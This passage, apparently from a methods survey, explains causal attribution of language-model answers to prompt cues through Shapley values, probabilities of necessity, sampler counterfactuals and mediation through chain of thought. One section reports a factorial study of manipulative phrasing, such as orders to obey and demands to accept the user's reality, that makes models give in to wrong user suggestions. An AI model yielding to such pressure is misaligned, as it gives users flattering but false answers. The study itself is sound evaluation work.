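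Gatto and Campbell expect some redundancy wherever an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, and more when those causes share a component. In their example, an exposed person can develop a disease in two ways, one requiring one further condition and the other requiring two different ones. If each condition is present in 40% of people, 6.4% will have all three and be redundant cases. If the second way instead requires the first way's condition plus one other, the figure is 16%. Cues may well share a component too. Arvin found that mentioning an option had little effect when the model considered it very implausible, so a suggestion seems to work only on an option that already has some appeal. The same may be true of position.

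### Contribution without difference

Kaiserman (2016) argues in *Cause and Context* that causes can contribute to different degrees even when none of them makes a difference. He accepts that causation is all or nothing, but holds that several events can cause something together, as two people can surround a tree by joining hands. Neither surrounds it alone, but the one with longer arms contributes more.

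Kaiserman's main example is a committee whose chair has two votes and whose three other members have one each. They vote unanimously to keep some old equipment, which later injures an employee. Three of the five votes were enough, so the motion would still have passed if any one member had voted against it, and no single member made a difference. Kaiserman's intuition is that the chair still contributed more than the others. This directly challenges Sober, who treats contributing and making a difference as the same issue.

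Kaiserman's measure applies to a group of causes that were jointly sufficient for an effect, with none of them superfluous. It compares how close each came to being sufficient alone:

contribution of cause *i* = P(effect | cause *i*) / Σ_j P(effect | cause *j*)

*Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman, 2020) illustrates it with a car crash caused by a drunk driver and a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.82, and the rain 0.18. In the committee, if each member is equally likely to vote either way, the probability of the injury is 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given another member's. The chair and one other member form a sufficient group, to which the chair contributes 0.875/(0.875 + 0.625), or 0.58, and the other member 0.42.

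Kaiserman's account handles redundancy better than removal does. If the suggestion and the position were each enough to guarantee B, Kaiserman would say that the answer was caused twice over and each cue contributed fully to one of the two causings. That describes the situation well but does not divide the answer between the cues.

When the measure does produce a division, the contributions sum to 1 only because the formula divides by their total. The formula also credits each cause with the baseline probability. Suppose B has a probability of 0.60 with neither cue, 0.90 with the suggestion alone, 0.62 with the position alone and 1 with both. From the probabilities with each cue alone, the formula gives the suggestion 59% and the position 41%, although the suggestion alone adds 30 percentage points and the position alone adds only 2.

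The result also depends on how common the other cause is. The original table does not strictly qualify, since both cues together raise B only to 0.75, but it illustrates the problem. If each cue occurs without the other, the probabilities of B are 0.50 and 0.25, and the suggestion's contribution is 67%. If each is accompanied by the other half the time, the probabilities become 0.625 and 0.50, and the contribution falls to 56%. Kaiserman accepts that degrees of contribution depend on context, noting that the driver's drunkenness would contribute less if the design of the tyres and the slope of the road also counted as causes. Beebee and Kaiserman doubt that the measure can support a sharp moral distinction between soldiers and civilians, because the same act can contribute a lot in some circumstances and little in others.

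Kaiserman's defence shows that degrees of contribution can be well defined, but these degrees measure how close a cause came to being sufficient by itself. Removing a cause tests how necessary it was. Redundant cues score high on sufficiency and low on necessity, while the gene and diet in phenylketonuria each score low on sufficiency and high on necessity. Necessity matters to someone deciding whether to delete a suggestion from a prompt, and sufficiency to someone worried about what the suggestion could do in other prompts.

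### A share of many answers and a share of one

Percentages can also mislead when there is only one cue. The model answers B with probability 0.50 when given the suggestion alone, and 0.10 without it. In 100 runs, B would appear about 50 times instead of 10, so about 40 of the 50 B answers, or 80%, are above the baseline. Epidemiologists call this proportion the excess fraction.

The 80% is a share of the 50 answers, not of the cause of each one. It does not show which 40 depended on the suggestion, and it does not include every answer in which the suggestion played a part. Gatto and Campbell distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure was a cause of the disease when it occurred. Some etiologic cases would have occurred later anyway. Similarly, the suggestion might have helped produce some of the 10 answers that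 would have been B without it.

Averages can also hide interactions. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill if exposed to either of two causes and one who falls ill only if exposed to both. Each cause alone makes half the group ill and both together make everyone ill, so the effects appear to add up. The same averages would arise if one person responded only to the first cause and the other only to the second. A set of test questions could likewise show no interaction on average between suggestion and position, even if either cue was enough on half the questions and both were necessary on the rest.

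*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013, dating from 2000) gives a precise way to ask about a single case, using the probability of necessity (PN). PN is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that the model would not have answered B without the suggestion, given that the user made it and the model answered B.

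Experiments alone cannot usually determine this number, because no run takes place both with and without the suggestion. They can limit it to a range, however. If p₁ is the probability of B with the suggestion and p₀ the probability without it, and the experimenter decides when to include the suggestion, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

If the probability of B is 0.50 with the suggestion and 0.10 without it, then between 80% and 100% of the B answers given with the suggestion depend on it. The share is 80% if every run that would have produced B without the suggestion also produces B with it. In 100 runs, 10 of the 50 B answers would then have been B anyway, and the other 40 depend on the suggestion. The share is 100% if the suggestion turns all 10 of those runs away from B, perhaps because the model sometimes shifts away from a suggested answer, and produces B in 50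 others.

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the suggestion never prevents B, the probability of necessity equals the excess fraction of 80%. Tian and Pearl criticise researchers for treating the excess fraction as a measure of attribution without stating this assumption. Other causal knowledge can also narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses what is known about the causal structure to rule out some possibilities.

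With the redundant cues, the answer again depends on which change the question is about. Given that both cues were present and the model answered B, the probability that the suggestion was necessary is between 0% and 11%, and the same range applies to the position. The probability that B required at least one of the cues is between 89% and 100%.

A probability of necessity expresses uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, whether this answer would have changed without a given cue. It is still not a share of the answer, because two cues could both be necessary for the same answer, just as both the gene and the diet are necessary in every case of phenylketonuria.

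### Replaying the same randomness

The randomness in a language model's output comes from the sampler, the part of the program that picks each token according to the model's probabilities. If an experimenter could keep the random draws fixed and delete the suggestion, they could check whether each B answer changed, a test that epidemiology does not offer.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, explain how this differs from an ordinary intervention. Running the model again without the suggestion produces a new, unrelated sample. A counterfactual asks what would have happened in the original run, with the same luck. To answer it, they use a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a random number *g*ₜ to the log-probability of each token *t*, and picks the token with the highest total:

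chosen token = argmaxₜ (log pₜ + gₜ)

When each *g*ₜ is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, this method picks every token with exactly the probability that the model gave it. The choice is fixed once the random numbers are fixed.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step so that they can replay the same random numbers after changing the text. They point out that reusing the initial random seed is not enough when the two inputs differ in length. Ravfogel and colleagues instead infer random numbers that could have produced an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to student writing. It infers random numbers that could have produced a student's work, changes the target score in the prompt, and replays those numbers to get a similar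 piece at a different level.

For a one-token answer to the migration question, Gumbel-max sampling would put the probability of necessity at exactly 80%, provided that the suggestion raises B's odds against every other option. This follows from a property called counterfactual stability, which means that when the random numbers stay the same, one token can replace another only if it has become more likely relative to it. Every run that would give B without the suggestion therefore also gives B with it. An experimenter could replay all 50 B answers without the suggestion, using the same random numbers, and identify the ones that change.

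That precision depends on the choice of sampler. Suppose that the suggestion lowers the probability of C, "distance decay", from 0.80 to 0.40 and raises B from 0.10 to 0.50, while A and D share the remaining 0.10. Another sampler might list the options from most to least probable, give each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, and draw one random number to pick the option. Without the suggestion, C covers 0 to 0.80 and B covers 0.80 to 0.90. With it, B comes first and covers 0 to 0.50, and C covers 0.50 to 0.90. A draw of 0.85 gives B without the suggestion and C with it, although the suggestion made B five times as likely. No draw gives B in both conditions, so the probability of necessity is 100%.

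Both samplers produce the same probabilities for every prompt, so experiments on the outputs cannot distinguish them. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) makes this point generally, and recommends Gumbel-max because its stability rules out results as strange as the one above. Ravfogel and colleagues also defend Gumbel-max as a convention, citing its long use in models of human choice. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, would instead choose whichever mechanism gives the least variable estimates. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calculates bounds across the mechanisms compatible with the data instead of choosing one.

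Whoever runs the model can look up which sampler it uses, so the counterfactual may have a definite answer for that system. But a different sampler could change that answer from 80% to 100% without changing the model or its probabilities, so the answer is a poor measure of how much the model relied on the suggestion.

Longer outputs weaken the method further. The stability guarantee covers only a single draw, and once two chains of thought diverge, the random numbers saved for one sentence are applied to the words of another. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens can break the guarantee even for a single draw. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that this kind of replay always favours the token the model originally produced, which may have little to do with what the text means.

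### What a stated share must specify

The claim "the suggestion accounts for 62% of the answer" is too vague to check. A usable version would specify a starting prompt with no suggestion and "pull factors" in fourth place. It would then say that, measured in probability, adding only the suggestion accounts for 62% of the two cues' joint effect, only moving "pull factors" to second place accounts for 23%, and the interaction between the cues accounts for 15%. This version states the causes, the baseline, the scale and the order of the changes, and it keeps the interaction separate. Anyone who divides the interaction between the cues needs to state the rule for splitting it.

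The statement must also make clear whether it concerns one prompt or an average over many, and whether the percentage is a share of an effect or a proportion of answers. A claim that a particular answer would have been different needs either a range, such as 80% to 100%, or a description of the sampler. When cues are redundant, the most informative statement may contain no individual shares, such as "Together the two cues raise the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.90, and either one alone would have done the same."

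## How much does each part of the prompt contribute?

The previous section's table of two cues and four conditions was invented, but an experimenter can fill in a real one by running every version of the prompt. It is harder to keep the number of versions manageable and to turn the results into one figure per cue. Designed experiments estimate each cue's contribution by fitting a statistical model to the results. Coalition methods, which come from game theory, average a cue's effect over many combinations of the other cues. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the answer is to each token, without requiring new prompts.

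### Switching several cues on and off

A factorial experiment tests every combination of several factors. An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, ran one on manipulative phrasing. They wrote two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), one putting accuracy first and the other putting the user's satisfaction first. They also added or left out four passages in the user's message:

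- directive control, an order to obey without arguing
- personal derogation, a taunt about the model's competence
- conditional approval, a promise to keep using the model if it gives the preferred answer
- reality denial, a demand that the model treat the user's description of reality as correct

Two system prompts and sixteen combinations of passages make 32 versions of each question. An and colleagues tested six models on multiple-choice questions from a pool of about 30,000 in English and Chinese. In one part of the study they recorded whether the answer was correct. In another, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to every prompt, and a judge model decided whether the reply gave in to it. For each model and outcome they fitted a regression:

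log-odds of giving in = β₀ + β_S·S + Σ_k β_k·D_k + Σ_k β_Sk·S·D_k

S is +1 for the system prompt that favours satisfaction and −1 for the one that favours accuracy. Each D_k is +1 if passage *k* is present and −1 if it is absent. Switching a factor on changes its variable by 2, so its average effect in log-odds is twice its coefficient. The interaction terms β_Sk measure how much a passage's effect depends on the system prompt.

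Converting the coefficients gives these multipliers for the odds that the model gives in to the wrong suggestion. An asterisk marks an effect too small to distinguish from none.

| Factor switched on | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt favouring satisfaction | × 9.7 | × 5.1 | × 3.2 |
| Reality denial | × 109 | × 4.9 | × 1.2* |
| Directive control | × 6.7 | × 2.6 | × 0.55 |
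| Conditional approval | × 6.9 | × 1.1* | × 0.62 |
| Personal derogation | × 3.3 | × 1.0* | × 0.91* |

For Qwen3-8B, these effects convert easily into shares of the total change in log-odds between the prompt with everything off and the prompt with everything on. The system prompt accounts for 38% of that change, reality denial for 37%, directive control for 22%, and the other two passages together for under 4%. But the same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the system prompt a share of more than 500%, because the four passages on balance made the model less likely to give in, which left the total change close to zero.

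Gemini's small average effect of reality denial is also misleading, because it combines two opposite effects that nearly cancelled out. Reality denial interacted strongly with the system prompt. Combining the average and interaction coefficients shows that it multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 under the accuracy prompt and by about 0.42 under the satisfaction prompt.

The regression has no terms for interactions between the four passages, so its coefficients would not show whether a taunt worked better after an order to obey. The data from the 32 conditions could be used to check this. The study also can't show how much the wrong suggestion contributed to giving in, because every prompt in that part included it.

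Some effects may have nothing to do with persuasion. Directive control more than doubled Gemini's odds of answering correctly, but cut Qwen3-8B's by more than half. An and colleagues suggest that orders make some models follow the required answer format more closely. Better formatting alone could have raised the score, since they counted any reply without a valid option as wrong.

A cue's measured effect also depends on how the experimenter words the rest of the prompt. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, tested how eight models responded to 200 stereotypes. The models changed their answers in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings of the same question and in 6.3% across three identical calls, so much of the apparent effect of wording was ordinary variation between calls. Wording and task still affected the overall scores. Estimates of a model's bias from 200 answers to a single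 template differed from the full benchmark's figure by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.9 points when the 200 answers were spread at random over many templates.

### What first place is worth

A choice model estimates the pull of a cue alongside the pull of the content. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investments, A and B, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to reply with one letter. For seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the two letters directly and modelled the gap between them:

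logit of A − logit of B = α + θ₁·Δμ + θ₂·ΔR + error

Δμ is the difference in expected return, and ΔR is the difference in a measure of risk that combines the standard deviation and the return. The constant α is the advantage an investment gets from being listed first with the label A, regardless of which investments are compared.

Each pair of investments appeared in both orders. Swapping the order reverses the sign of the content's contribution to the gap but doesn't change α, the contribution of position. Half the sum of the two gaps therefore gives the position effect, and half their difference gives the content effect. For Qwen3-14B, α was 1.38, which multiplies the odds of the first option by about 4. Each extra percentage point of return added 0.63 to the gap, so being listed first had about the same effect as 2.2 extra percentage points of return.

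That advantage often did not change the choice. Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs in which a model chose the same slot in both orders, meaning that position had decided the outcome. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of pairs where the model valued the two investments about equally. Arvin's finding about implausible options fits this pattern.

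Buchanan and Foster also let four of the models reason before choosing. Reasoning generally made the models respond more strongly to the investments as well, so the last two columns below divide α by each model's response to an extra point of return.

| Model | α without reasoning | α with reasoning | Worth in points of return, without | Worth in points of return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
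| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

Position bias grew in all four models, even after this adjustment. By contrast, step-by-step reasoning reduced it for Li and colleagues' smallest model on exam questions. This may be because reasoning can find the right answer to an exam question, which would reduce the influence of position, whereas there is no right answer to how much risk a return is worth. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the reasoning may rationalise the position bias.

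We can conclude little from the change of sign for Qwen3-8B, because its α without reasoning was 0.30 on pairs chosen for statistical efficiency but averaged about −0.99 on random pairs. A single α is an average over the pairs the experimenter chose to include, and for this model even the sign depends on that choice.

An option's position is relatively easy to study because the experimenter controls it, but many features of its content are correlated with each other. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between baby names, among other things, in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the name that was more popular in 2020 72% of the time, and the one that was more popular in 2000 69% of the time. Names popular in one year are often popular in the other, so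 the two win rates partly measure the same preference. A regression can separate them only to the extent that the names' relative popularity differed between the two years, and Blumer and colleagues warn that it may shift weight from one feature to another correlated with it. Order doesn't have this problem because the models saw each pair both ways, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first 82% of the time.

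### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply it to a prompt, let *N* be the set of *m* drivers and let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the answer when only the drivers in *S* are present. The Shapley value of driver *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

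The last bracket is the effect of adding driver *i* to a prompt that already contains *S*. The factor before it is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the drivers in *S* come before *i*.

Two cues can be added in only two orders. In the invented table, the suggestion raises the probability of "pull factors" by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The favoured position raises it by 0.15 if added first and 0.25 if added second, so its value is 0.20. The two values sum to the joint effect of 0.65, of which the suggestion accounts for 69% and the position for 31%.

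The property that makes the parts sum to the total is called efficiency. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, state it for prompts as

Σᵢ φᵢ = v(N) − v(∅)

where ∅ is the prompt with none of the drivers. It holds because, in any one order, the steps from the empty prompt to the full one must add up to the whole change, and an average of such sums is still the whole change. Removing one driver at a time lacks this property, which is why the shares by removal in the previous section added up to 115%.

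The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same differences but gives every subset equal weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2^(m−1)) Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

With two causes, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value, but with three or more the two can differ. Suppose three interchangeable cues raise a probability by 0.60 only when all three are present. Each cue's Shapley value is 0.20. Each cue's Banzhaf value is 0.15, because adding the cue makes a difference to only one of the four subsets of the other two cues, and the three values sum to 0.45. If any two cues are enough, the Shapley values are still 0.20, but the Banzhaf values rise to 0.30 and sum to 0.90. The Banzhaf value therefore lacks efficiency, the property that the values always sum to the total effect.

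A driver's Banzhaf value is the average effect of switching it on when every combination of the other drivers is equally likely. In a full factorial experiment, this is the driver's main effect. If drivers interact only in pairs, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same, which is why the effects in An and colleagues' regression add up to the total on the log-odds scale.

### Anchors and their attributions

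People who see an arbitrary number before estimating a quantity tend to guess closer to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested six small, older language models for this effect and calculated exact Banzhaf values for the anchor. In one prompt, a roulette wheel lands on 10 (or 65), and the model has to judge whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations is larger or smaller than that number, then give its best guess. Valencia-Clavijo split such prompts into four fields: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the number itself. Four fields have 16 subsets, few enough to test them all.

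Valencia-Clavijo compared two measures between the low and high anchors. The behavioural measure was the average guess implied by the model's probabilities for the 101 answers from 0% to 100%. The attribution measure was the Banzhaf value of the number field, averaged over the same answers, with the log-probability of each answer as the payoff.

The model's average guess and the anchor's attribution often moved together. On one question, changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised Gemma-2B's average guess from 23.4% to 52.1%, and the rise in the anchor's attribution corresponded to multiplying an answer's probability by 11.5. But for GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the guesses by 4 to 11 points in all ten main prompts and lowered the anchor's attribution in eight of them. For Phi-2, the sizes didn't match in one prompt, where the guess rose by only 2.1 points though the attribution corresponded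 to a factor of 3.6.

These results are compatible because the average guess depends on how probability is distributed among the 101 answers, while the attribution gives each answer equal weight, however improbable it is. If the high anchor made every answer twice as likely relative to other text, the attribution would rise but the average guess would not change. If it made a few high answers more likely and many already improbable ones even less likely, the average guess could rise while the attribution fell. An experimenter who wants to know why a model guessed high should therefore use either the guess itself or the probability of that particular answer as the payoff.

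### Too many subsets

Each additional driver doubles the number of subsets, so an experimenter has to test 16 prompts for four drivers, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. An experimenter who can only sample answers, not read their probabilities, also has to run each prompt repeatedly. With 100 runs for each of the four conditions in the invented table, the suggestion's Shapley value of 0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.04.

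Naudot and colleagues show that sampling can also break efficiency. The calculation uses most subsets more than once, with a plus sign in one place and a minus sign in another. If the model runs again each time, it may give a different answer, and the two terms no longer cancel. Averaging several runs makes the discrepancy smaller but does not guarantee that it disappears. They compare four methods:

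| Method | Model calls for 10 parts | Do the parts sum to the total? | Do equal contributors get equal values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: run the model afresh for every term | 10,240 | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Cached: run each subset once and reuse the result | 1,024 | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window: vary three neighbouring parts at a time and keep the rest | 64 | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
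| Leave-one-out: remove each part once | 11 | Not guaranteed | Yes |

Caching restores efficiency, but the values may then sum to the result of a single unrepresentative run. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make a model look less random than it is. They tested the methods on GPT-4.1-mini with lists of a patient's symptoms, using the similarity between the model's replies as the payoff. The cached values were the most consistently close to the standard values, while the leave-one-out values fluctuated.

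For long inputs, researchers usually sample subsets instead of testing them all. KernelSHAP, a widely used method, fits an additive model to the sampled results, with weights chosen so that the fit would give exact Shapley values if it included every subset. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* that KernelSHAP can need thousands of runs to explain one answer from a model that reads images. They trained a second network to predict the Shapley values from the model's internal state, which was 187 times faster. However, the second network learns from KernelSHAP estimates, so training it still requires running KernelSHAP on the training examples.

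### Sensitivity and removal

Gradient attribution avoids the subsets altogether, but it needs access to the model's weights. A language model converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Calculus gives the rate at which the answer's score would change if each of those numbers changed slightly, and this rate is the gradient. A common way to get one figure per token is to multiply each number by its gradient and add up the results:

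score of token i = Σ_d e_{i,d} · ∂F / ∂e_{i,d}

Here F is the answer's probability or logit, and e_{i,d} is the *d*th number in the token's embedding. One backward pass through the model gives every token's score, however long the prompt is.

The gradient measures local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of removing a token. Suppose each of the two cues in the migration example could vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the log-odds of "pull factors" changed linearly with each cue. With both cues present, the probability's gradient with respect to the suggestion would be 0.41, while removing the suggestion lowers the probability by 0.50. With both absent, the gradient would be 0.20, while adding the suggestion raises the probability by 0.40.

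The gap can be much larger. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input back to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A model that already gives its answer a probability close to 1 can behave the same way. Deleting the user's remark might change that probability even though a small change to the remark would not.

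Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

These values also sum to the total change between the two inputs. With the imaginary dials, the suggestion gets 0.43 and the position 0.22, or 67% and 33%. The Shapley values were 0.45 and 0.20. Both pairs sum to the whole effect of 0.65, so a correct sum can't identify one true division. The path also runs through embeddings that correspond to no text, since nothing is halfway between a word and its absence.

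### Prompts with holes in them

Removing part of a prompt can leave text that nobody would write. In Valencia-Clavijo's template, taking out the number leaves nothing after "landed on" in the sentence about the roulette wheel, and the question about whether a percentage is larger or smaller has no number to compare it with. Keeping only the number leaves "65. 65?". Half of the eight comparisons behind each Banzhaf value use prompts without the request for a best guess. Part of the anchor's measured contribution may therefore be the effect of completing an incomplete sentence.

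Other designs reduce this problem. An and colleagues' passages are complete sentences, so the prompt reads normally with or without them. Removing a symptom from Naudot and colleagues' lists also leaves a sensible prompt, though it describes a different patient. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues leave the text in place and block the model from using the chosen tokens, which avoids broken grammar but may put the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training. Gradient methods have a similar problem when their baseline is an all-zero embedding. To measure the effect of a user's suggestion, replacing it with a neutral remark of similar length is often better than deleting it.

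The results also depend on how the experimenter divides the prompt into units. Suppose the user in the migration example suggests "pull factors" twice, and the second mention adds nothing to the first. If both mentions count as one unit, the Shapley shares are still 69% for the suggestion and 31% for the position. If each mention is a separate unit, the two mentions and the position each get a third. The position's share rises from 31% to 33%, and neither mention looks more important than the position, although the model's answers haven't changed. A factorial experiment has the same weakness, because the experimenter has to decide which passages count as one factor.

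Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues had to make this choice on a larger scale. An image can take up more than a thousand tokens, far more than the question about it, so they grouped neighbouring image patches into larger units to balance the two. This is reasonable, but a different grouping could give different values.

### Objections to Shapley explanations

Supporters of Shapley values often point out that no other rule satisfies both efficiency and a few other plausible conditions, such as giving equal values to drivers that always contribute equally and zero to a driver that never changes anything. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) reply in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the values are unique only once the payoff is fixed. Researchers define a subset's payoff in different ways, so the same model can have several sets of Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend using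 an explicit baseline for the missing features.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*. Filling in a missing feature with values that usually accompany the features still present can give credit to a feature that the model ignores but that is correlated with one it uses. Filling in values without regard to the other features avoids this error but may test the model on combinations it would never encounter.

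In *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) defend the second approach. They argue that because the question is how the model's inputs cause its output, the right method is to intervene on the inputs and ignore correlations in the outside world. This is convincing for cues in a prompt, because deleting a user's remark is such an intervention, but it does not solve the problem of unnatural prompts.

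Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values do not show what would change a result. The two redundant cues from the previous section each have a Shapley value of 0.40, but deleting just one would change nothing. Similarly, each cue in the earlier three-cue example has a value of 0.20 whether the effect needs two cues or all three. The model behaves differently in these two cases, but the formula splits the cues' joint effect equally in both.

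One solution is to report interactions separately. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal, 2020) assigns values to single features and to pairs, which together sum to the total. For the invented table, this gives 0.40 for the suggestion, 0.15 for the position and 0.10 for their interaction. For the redundant cues, it gives 0.80 for each cue and −0.80 for their interaction, and this large negative value makes the redundancy obvious. The drawback is a longer list, since ten drivers have 45 pairs.

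*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) constructs small classifiers in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one does not. The paper calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) proposes keeping Shapley's formula but changing the payoff to avoid these cases. Effects can also cancel outside constructed examples. Reality denial had opposite effects on Gemini 2.5 Pro under the two system prompts, and these averaged out to almost nothing.

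The values can also be defended as useful in practice. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues combined their values into a score for how much a model relies on the text of a question instead of the image. When they sorted answers from nine models into ten groups by this score, accuracy fell from 96% in the lowest group to 15% in the highest. The relationship is strong, but the benchmark tests cases where the image contradicts the usual answer, such as bananas that are not yellow, so a score for relying on the text ought to predict errors.

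In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as Shapley values and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output will respond when a feature changes. They recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model on it directly. For example, to find out whether the model would still answer "pull factors" without the user's remark, one can delete the remark and run the prompt again.

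## How much of a cue's influence passes through the written reasoning?

The methods for prompts give each cue a single figure, whatever route its influence takes. In the migration example, the user's remark alone raises the probability of "pull factors" (B) from 0.10 to 0.50. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of that rise comes through the chain of thought and how much comes directly from the prompt. It treats the chain of thought as a mediator, which is something between a cause and its outcome that passes on some of the cause's influence.

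The standard definitions of direct and indirect effects come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. To isolate the drug's direct effect, one would give patients the drug but keep their aspirin at the amount they took before. The indirect effect is harder to isolate because holding other variables fixed doesn't remove the direct effect. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug.

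Nobody can run this experiment on people, because the only way to find out how much aspirin a patient would take on the drug is to give them the drug, and then they are no longer untreated. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, recounts that researchers abandoned these quantities for nine years after James Robins and Sander Greenland pointed out the problem in 1992.

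An experimenter can run both conditions on a language model. They let the model write a chain of thought after the prompt with the remark, paste that chain after the prompt without the remark, and measure the probability of B. Medical studies also have to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. With a language model, the sampler uses fresh random numbers for each token, so only the prompt affects both the chain and the answer.

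### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

Let x₀ be the prompt without the remark and x₁ the prompt with it. Let c₀ be a chain that the model writes after x₀, and c₁ a chain that it writes after x₁. Pairing each prompt with each kind of chain gives four values of p(x, c), the probability of B. Suppose that their averages over many chains are:

| Prompt when the model answers | Chain of thought | Probability of B |
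|---|---|---|
| Without the remark (x₀) | Written without it (c₀) | 0.10 |
| With the remark (x₁) | Written without it (c₀) | 0.20 |
| Without the remark (x₀) | Written with it (c₁) | 0.30 |
| With the remark (x₁) | Written with it (c₁) | 0.50 |

The natural direct effect is the result of adding the remark to the prompt while keeping the reasoning that the model wrote without it:

natural direct effect = E[p(x₁, c₀)] − E[p(x₀, c₀)] = 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10

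The natural indirect effect is the result of changing only the reasoning:

natural indirect effect = E[p(x₀, c₁)] − E[p(x₀, c₀)] = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

E is the average over chains. "Natural" means that the chain is one the model would write in the stated condition, whereas a controlled direct effect uses a chain the experimenter chooses. This difference can matter a lot. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug that helps the patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin without the drug. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the drug cures the patient.

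### Half or three quarters

In the table, the direct and indirect effects add up to 0.30, but the total effect is 0.40. The remaining 0.10 is the interaction between the remark and the reasoning it prompted. The proportion mediated (the indirect effect divided by the total) is 0.20/0.40, or 50%, if the interaction is counted separately, and 0.30/0.40, or 75%, if it is counted as part of the indirect effect.

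Both conventions are in use, sometimes under the same name. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines the natural indirect effect with the cause present in both terms, which here means

E[p(x₁, c₁)] − E[p(x₁, c₀)] = 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30

According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had called this the total indirect effect and paired it with a "pure" direct effect, which Pearl later renamed "natural". The two add up to the whole effect (0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40). As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, the whole effect can also be split into a pure indirect effect and a total direct effect, here 0.20 each.

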